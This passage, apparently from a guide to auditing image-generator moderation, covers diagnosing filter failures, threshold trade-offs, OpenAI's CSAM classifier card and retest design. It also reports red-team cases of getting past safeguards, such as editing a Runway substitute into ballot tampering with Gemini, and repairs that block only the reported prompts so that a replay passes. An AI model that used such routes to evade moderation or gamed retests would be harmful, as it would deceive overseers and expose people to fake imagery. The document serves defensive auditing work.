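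The finding changed slightly as it spread. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind the Spaces that ranked as most relevant. Loupia describes these as the nine most used editing tools, which is a different claim. A machine-written entry in a public incident database, OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), refers to seven of nine tools without explaining how the researchers chose them. A reader could easily conclude that 78% of all such tools make fake nudes. An auditor who expects officials to use a finding should describe the sample and how it was selected in the same sentence as the headline number.

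On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The project's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), reports that the prototype found such Spaces and presents this as evidence that automatic detection is feasible. A working detector would be more useful to a host with 1.5 million apps than a list of seven models, because uploaders can replace a deleted Space within minutes.

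## Fixing the failure and testing the fix

A developer who receives a report of a moderation failure has to find out which layer let the image through and decide what to change. The auditor then tests whether the change worked and what else it affected.

### Finding the layer that failed

In the umbrella example, one editing request produced a forbidden umbrella in 18 of 200 repeats, and the service blocked another 12 pictures at the output stage. The auditor could only guess that the image filter was at fault, but the developer can check this in its logs, which record each layer's result.

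Suppose all 12 blocked pictures contained umbrellas. The generator then drew an umbrella in 30 of the 200 requests, or 15%, and the image filter caught 12 of those 30, or 40%. The failure rate is

0.15 × (1 − 0.40) = 9%

If further training made the generator draw half as many umbrellas, the rate would fall to 4.5%. Retraining the filter to catch 90% of umbrellas would cut it to 1.5%, so the filter is the better place to start. Doing both would give 0.75%, but only if the remaining umbrellas were as easy to detect as the old ones, and they may be harder to detect. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, the checks missed a larger share of violations in the mode that produced fewer of them.

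The logs usually point to one of these repairs:

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewers disagree about whether the picture breaks the policy | Unclear policy | Rewrite the clause and add examples |
| The request openly asked for an umbrella and the prompt filter passed it | Blind prompt filter | Retrain the prompt filter or replace its word list with a language model |
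| A harmless request produced an umbrella | Generator too willing | Train the generator further |
| The picture scored just below the image filter's threshold | Threshold too high | Lower the threshold |
| The picture scored far below the threshold | Image filter that can't recognise closed umbrellas | Retrain the filter on labelled examples |
| No filter examined the picture | Missing layer | Add a check at that point |
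| No repair is ready and the harm is serious | Any of the above | Restrict the feature for now |

Policy questions come first, because reviewers can't label examples for a filter until they agree on what it should block. A policy may also leave out a harm. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how AI tools handled false claims about elections in 2026. Grok's reply included "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities", according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Grok may have been wrong about its own rules, but if it was right, retraining a filter to follow the policy more closely wouldn't have helped.

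Some filters can apply a new policy almost immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner works from the text of the policy, so the company can change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, about a public model built on the same approach, warns that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. A developer could reasonably rewrite the policy on the day the audit report arrives and collect examples for a retrained filter afterwards.

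Adding a layer makes most sense when no existing layer checks the whole request. A photograph and an editing instruction can each look harmless but together produce a forbidden image. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses uploaded pictures and prompts together to catch malicious edits.

Restricting a feature, for example by turning off editing for photographs of people, is crude but works immediately, even against variations that nobody has found yet. It also takes the feature away from everyone who used it properly.

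Some systems draw a safe substitute instead of refusing. When the Brennan Center's testers asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary mail in place of the ballots. The testers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to change the mail to ballots, which it did. An audit of Runway alone would have recorded a harmless picture. When a small edit could turn the substitute into a violation, refusing is probably the better fix.

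### What a lower threshold costs

Developers often try lowering a filter's threshold first because it takes only minutes. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 images that break the policy and 99,000 that the policy permits. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate from 90% to 97% and the false block rate from 1% to 3%.

| | Old threshold | New threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 900 | 970 | 70 more |
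| Violations delivered | 100 | 30 | 70 fewer |
| Permitted images blocked | 990 | 2,970 | 1,980 more |
| Share of blocked images that broke the policy | 48% | 25% | 23 points lower |

The new threshold blocks about 28 more permitted images for each extra violation it stops, so it is worthwhile only if delivering a violation does more than 28 times as much harm as blocking a permitted image. That seems unlikely for an image of an umbrella but is clearly true for a fake nude of a real person.

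The two kinds of error also affect different people. A delivered violation can hurt someone who has never used the service, such as the person in the fake nude. That person had no say in the threshold and may never learn which company's filter failed. False blocks affect users, most of whom lose a minute, but a few groups may get a large share of the blocks. If the filter confuses closed umbrellas with walking sticks, people who want pictures of their grandparents might get many of the extra 1,980 blocks.

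Both kinds of error hurt the developer, through lost customers, complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity. The developer probably notices false blocks sooner, because the blocked users know something went wrong and can complain. The people harmed by a delivered image may not know it exists.

The trade-off depends on how common violations are. If only 100 of the 100,000 images broke the policy, the same change would stop 7 more violations and block 1,998 more permitted images, or about 285 for each extra violation stopped. A developer should therefore calculate this ratio from ordinary traffic. Violations are common in an auditor's hostile test set, so a ratio calculated from it would be misleadingly low.

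To block fewer harmless requests, the developer could use the lower threshold only where the harm is greatest, such as for edits of uploaded photographs of people. But changing a threshold always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better filter.

### How OpenAI documented a better filter

OpenAI's model card for its child sexual abuse material (CSAM) classifier, published on 16 November 2026, is a useful example of how to document a filter. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the classifier estimates whether a new image might also be abusive. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped OpenAI train and evaluate it on access-controlled data from past cases.

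The card separates offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of labelled images, from online evaluation, which uses real uploads. OpenAI estimated that, on uploads, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

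That would be an improvement, because reviewers would have about half as many images to look at. But the comparison with the old tool can't show how many abusive images both tools miss. Only offline tests or a review of unflagged uploads can estimate that.

Precision can differ greatly between the two kinds of evaluation. Suppose a bicycle filter catches 90% of bicycles and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures. If half the pictures in an offline test show bicycles, the filter's precision is 99%. If only one upload in 10,000 shows a bicycle, then among a million uploads the same filter flags 90 of the 100 bicycles and about 10,000 other pictures, so its precision is 0.9%.

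OpenAI explains this difference in the card, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free moderation tool that now includes the classifier, so it has some interest in praising the classifier. Still, the explanation matters to anyone who hires reviewers, because a company that planned its staffing from the offline precision could get far more false alarms than it could handle.

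Early results from other companies can't be compared with each other, because they measure different things:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision above a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | The company's decisions about accounts, as well as the classifier |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one type of image |

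The most worrying result in the card is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main detection signal flagged 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abusive images in the Black-tagged group 2.5 to 4 times as often as in the others. This gap is unlikely to be sampling error. Even if the group had only 100 images, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be about 52 to 70%.

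An overall average could easily hide such a gap. If Black-tagged images made up a tenth of the test set and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its overall detection rate would still be 85%.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They add that US racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. Other makers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products are better or worse.

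The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and states that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. According to ROOST, it calls for shared, independent benchmarks. A developer could document an image generator's filters in the same way, with separate detection rates for photographs and drawings, or for open and closed umbrellas. The developer needs the same breakdown after a repair, because a higher average may come entirely from groups the filter already handled well.

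### Training the generator on the failures

If harmless requests produce forbidden pictures, the developer can train the generator to draw something else. CA, one of the retrained models in the DREAM tests, shows how this works. Its training makes the pictures for an unsafe phrase resemble those for a safe one. In simplified form, it reduces

‖ε_θ(z_t, c_unsafe, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c_safe, t)‖²

where ε_θ is again the network's noise prediction, and c_unsafe and c_safe are the two encoded phrases. The training holds the second prediction fixed and moves the first towards it. With "a man holding an umbrella" as the unsafe phrase and "a man" as the safe one, the generator gradually learns to leave out the umbrella.

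Retraining works best for phrases similar to those in the training data. The DREAM paper (Li et al.) notes that retrained models may still fail when a prompt uses a metaphor or only implies the forbidden content. An adversarial search can find such prompts to use as training examples.

The models that Li and colleagues trained on DREAM's prompts also became more resistant to unseen harmful prompts. This matters because a model could learn to resist the training prompts without becoming safer in general. A developer who copies the approach should also test with prompts from people and from other search methods, because new prompts from DREAM would probably resemble the training prompts and so be easier to resist.

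A fixed list of unseen prompts is also an easier test than a new search. Auditors therefore need to run a new search against a generator trained on DREAM's prompts to measure how well it withstands a determined user.

Training can also make the generator worse at harmless requests. Li and colleagues say that earlier safety methods had acceptable effects on ordinary pictures "under their own evaluation protocols", but the results might differ under other protocols. Their main claim for DREAM's prompts is that training on them makes a generator more resistant, so a developer has to measure the effect on picture quality separately.

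One way to check whether the fix has reduced image quality is to generate pairs of pictures from the old and new models, using the same harmless prompts and initial noise. People then choose the better picture in each pair without knowing which model made it. If quality hasn't changed, they should choose each model's pictures about half the time. With 400 pairs the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so this test would miss a small loss in quality.

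The prompts should include close neighbours of the forbidden content, such as parasols, walking sticks and people in the rain. A general quality score over thousands of pictures would barely change if only the parasols got worse.

### Why replaying the old findings isn't enough

Sending the reported requests again after a repair is worthwhile, because any request that still works proves that the repair is incomplete. But a developer could pass this test by blocking only exact matches to those requests, and changing one word would get around the block.

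Few developers would cheat so openly, but the same thing can happen by accident in less obvious ways. Engineers tend to keep adjusting a filter until it blocks the reported cases, and a model trained on a small set of prompts can learn their wording rather than the reason they worked. After OpenAI added safeguards against the prompts Mindgard had reported, Mindgard said another route still worked.

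Too few repeats can also make a repair look better than it is. Fifty repeats make this unlikely for a request that originally failed 9% of the time. If the repair changed nothing, the request would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 50.

### Designing the retest

A good retest combines the reported findings with cases the developer has never seen. Suppose an audit found 60 different requests that produce umbrellas, and the auditor gives the developer 40 of them. Of the remaining 20, ten have the same causes as the reported ones, such as closed umbrellas in street photographs, and ten have causes that don't appear in the report.

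The auditor must sort the findings by cause before dividing them into those to report and those to withhold for testing the fix. If near-copies of the same request end up in both groups, a fix that blocks the reported one will probably block the withheld one too, and will look more general than it is.

The auditor also runs a new search on the repaired system and should adapt it to the repair. For example, if the developer retrained the image filter on closed umbrellas, the search might try umbrellas that are partly hidden or drawn in an unusual style. Reusing only the old strategies would test little more than a replay does. The auditor should also run the new search on the old version, if the developer has kept it. A search that finds nothing on either version provides little evidence about the repair.

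The results might look like this:

| Test | Old version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the 40 reported findings, 50 times each | 40 still work | 1 still works |
| 10 withheld findings with the same causes | 10 still work | 6 still work |
| 10 withheld findings with other causes | 10 still work | 9 still work |
| Fresh search with 4,000 requests | 16 failures | 10 failures |
| 300 allowed requests | 18 blocked | 36 blocked |

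The developer has mostly blocked particular requests without fixing the causes. In the replay, 39 of the 40 findings no longer worked, but six of the ten withheld findings with the same causes still do. Failures in the fresh search fell from 16 to 10, which could easily be chance. The service also blocks twice as many allowed requests as before.

The increase in over-blocking is unlikely to be due to chance. If the service newly blocked 21 requests and newly allowed 3, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0003. The developer should probably withdraw this repair and try another.

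The developer can't fix failures that the auditor withholds. For umbrellas, delaying the fix by a few weeks does no harm. But if the failures could hurt real people, the auditor should report all of them immediately and rely on the fresh search for unseen cases. After the retest, the auditor should hand over any findings it withheld and replace them before the next retest.

A developer's own fixed test set can become less reliable in the same way. If engineers tune several versions in a row against the same prompts, better scores may partly reflect a fit to those particular prompts. OpenAI limits its conclusions about Images 2.5 to its fixed test set and the configurations it tested.

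The Images 2.5 results also show why a retest needs separate figures for each category. Both generators in the release, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, had a lower overall rate of unsafe images than Images 2.0. But for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the rate rose from 2.45% with Images 2.0 to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare. These percentages are consistent with 6, 7 and 8 failures in 245 prompts, and OpenAI says the increases aren't statistically significant. The increases are a reason to run a larger test in this category, but they don't show that the safeguards got worse.

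### The Brennan Center's repeated tests

Outside tests in 2026 provide some evidence that safeguards can weaken between versions. The Brennan Center ran its first study of AI and election falsehoods from February to August. Its researchers gave six chatbots false claims about elections, and all six declined to endorse them. The researchers also asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio, and every tool produced something convincing. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) described how easily users could get past the election safeguards of six popular models.

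In October the centre sent its image prompts again to six generators. Only one company had made real safety improvements, according to Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*. Ahmed's account suggests that this was OpenAI, and describes these changes:

| System | First round | October |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, asked for a fake executive order on mail voting | Refused in April | Made the image, with some garbled text |
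| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No longer did so |
| ChatGPT, asked to illustrate election fraud | Sometimes made realistic fakes | Consistently made cartoons |
| ChatGPT's fast mode, asked for a fake Homeland Security memo | Removed a "fictional" watermark on request | Made a cartoon of the memo |
| ChatGPT's slower mode, asked for the same memo | Refused to remove the watermark | Refused the whole request |

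Of the two changes for the worse, only Meta AI's involved accepting a request it had previously refused. Gemini's change was in labelling. Its images became harder to recognise as fakes, but this doesn't show whether Gemini accepts more requests. The title of Ahmed and Doyle's article overstates what these two examples show.

A single changed answer is also weak evidence of a general decline. Suppose Meta AI refused this request 70% of the time in both April and October. If the testers asked once in each month, there would still be a 21% chance of a refusal in April and an image in October. But the October image does prove that someone relying on an old audit can't treat an earlier refusal as a guarantee.

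The ChatGPT results show that each mode needs its own test. In the first round, an auditor who tested only the slower mode would have missed the fast mode's weaker behaviour.

NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, used a different set of prompts and got much worse results for OpenAI. In late October, its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard was probably testing Images 2.5. OpenAI's own test of that release found unsafe images for 0.35% of political prompts with one generator and 0.71% with the other.

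These results can all be true because the Brennan Center asked for images about election fraud, NewsGuard asked for images about candidates, and OpenAI counted violations of its own policy. A picture can support a false claim without breaking that policy. A fix for one kind of election image may not work for another, so a retest should include related topics as well as the reported one.

### When to repeat an audit

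An audit needs repeating whenever the developer changes something that could affect the result, such as the generator, a filter, a threshold or the policy. New features and modes need their own tests. A newly published attack is also a good reason to search again, even if the system hasn't changed, because the old audit may not have tried anything like it.

Version numbers alone are a poor guide to whether moderation has changed, because OpenAI can change the policy that its Safety Reasoner applies without releasing a new generator. Help Net Security reports that new models often launch with stricter policies, so an audit in launch week may test a system at its most cautious. Repeating part of the audit a month or two later would be sensible.

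Annual audits are too infrequent for the largest services. OpenAI released three versions of its image generator between April and November 2026, and an auditor who tested only the first would have no direct evidence about the other two.

Running a full search after every small change would be too expensive, but a fixed set of requests can show when one is needed. Suppose an auditor sends 300 hostile requests each month to a service that normally fails on 1% of them, and investigates if there are eight or more failures. If the failure rate hasn't changed, about 1% of months will produce a false alarm. If the rate rises to 3%, the auditor has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the rise in any one month, and at 5% the chance is about 98%.

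The developer shouldn't see these requests, and the auditor should replace some of them regularly. The monthly test should also include allowed requests, since failures might fall only because the service has started to block far more of everything.
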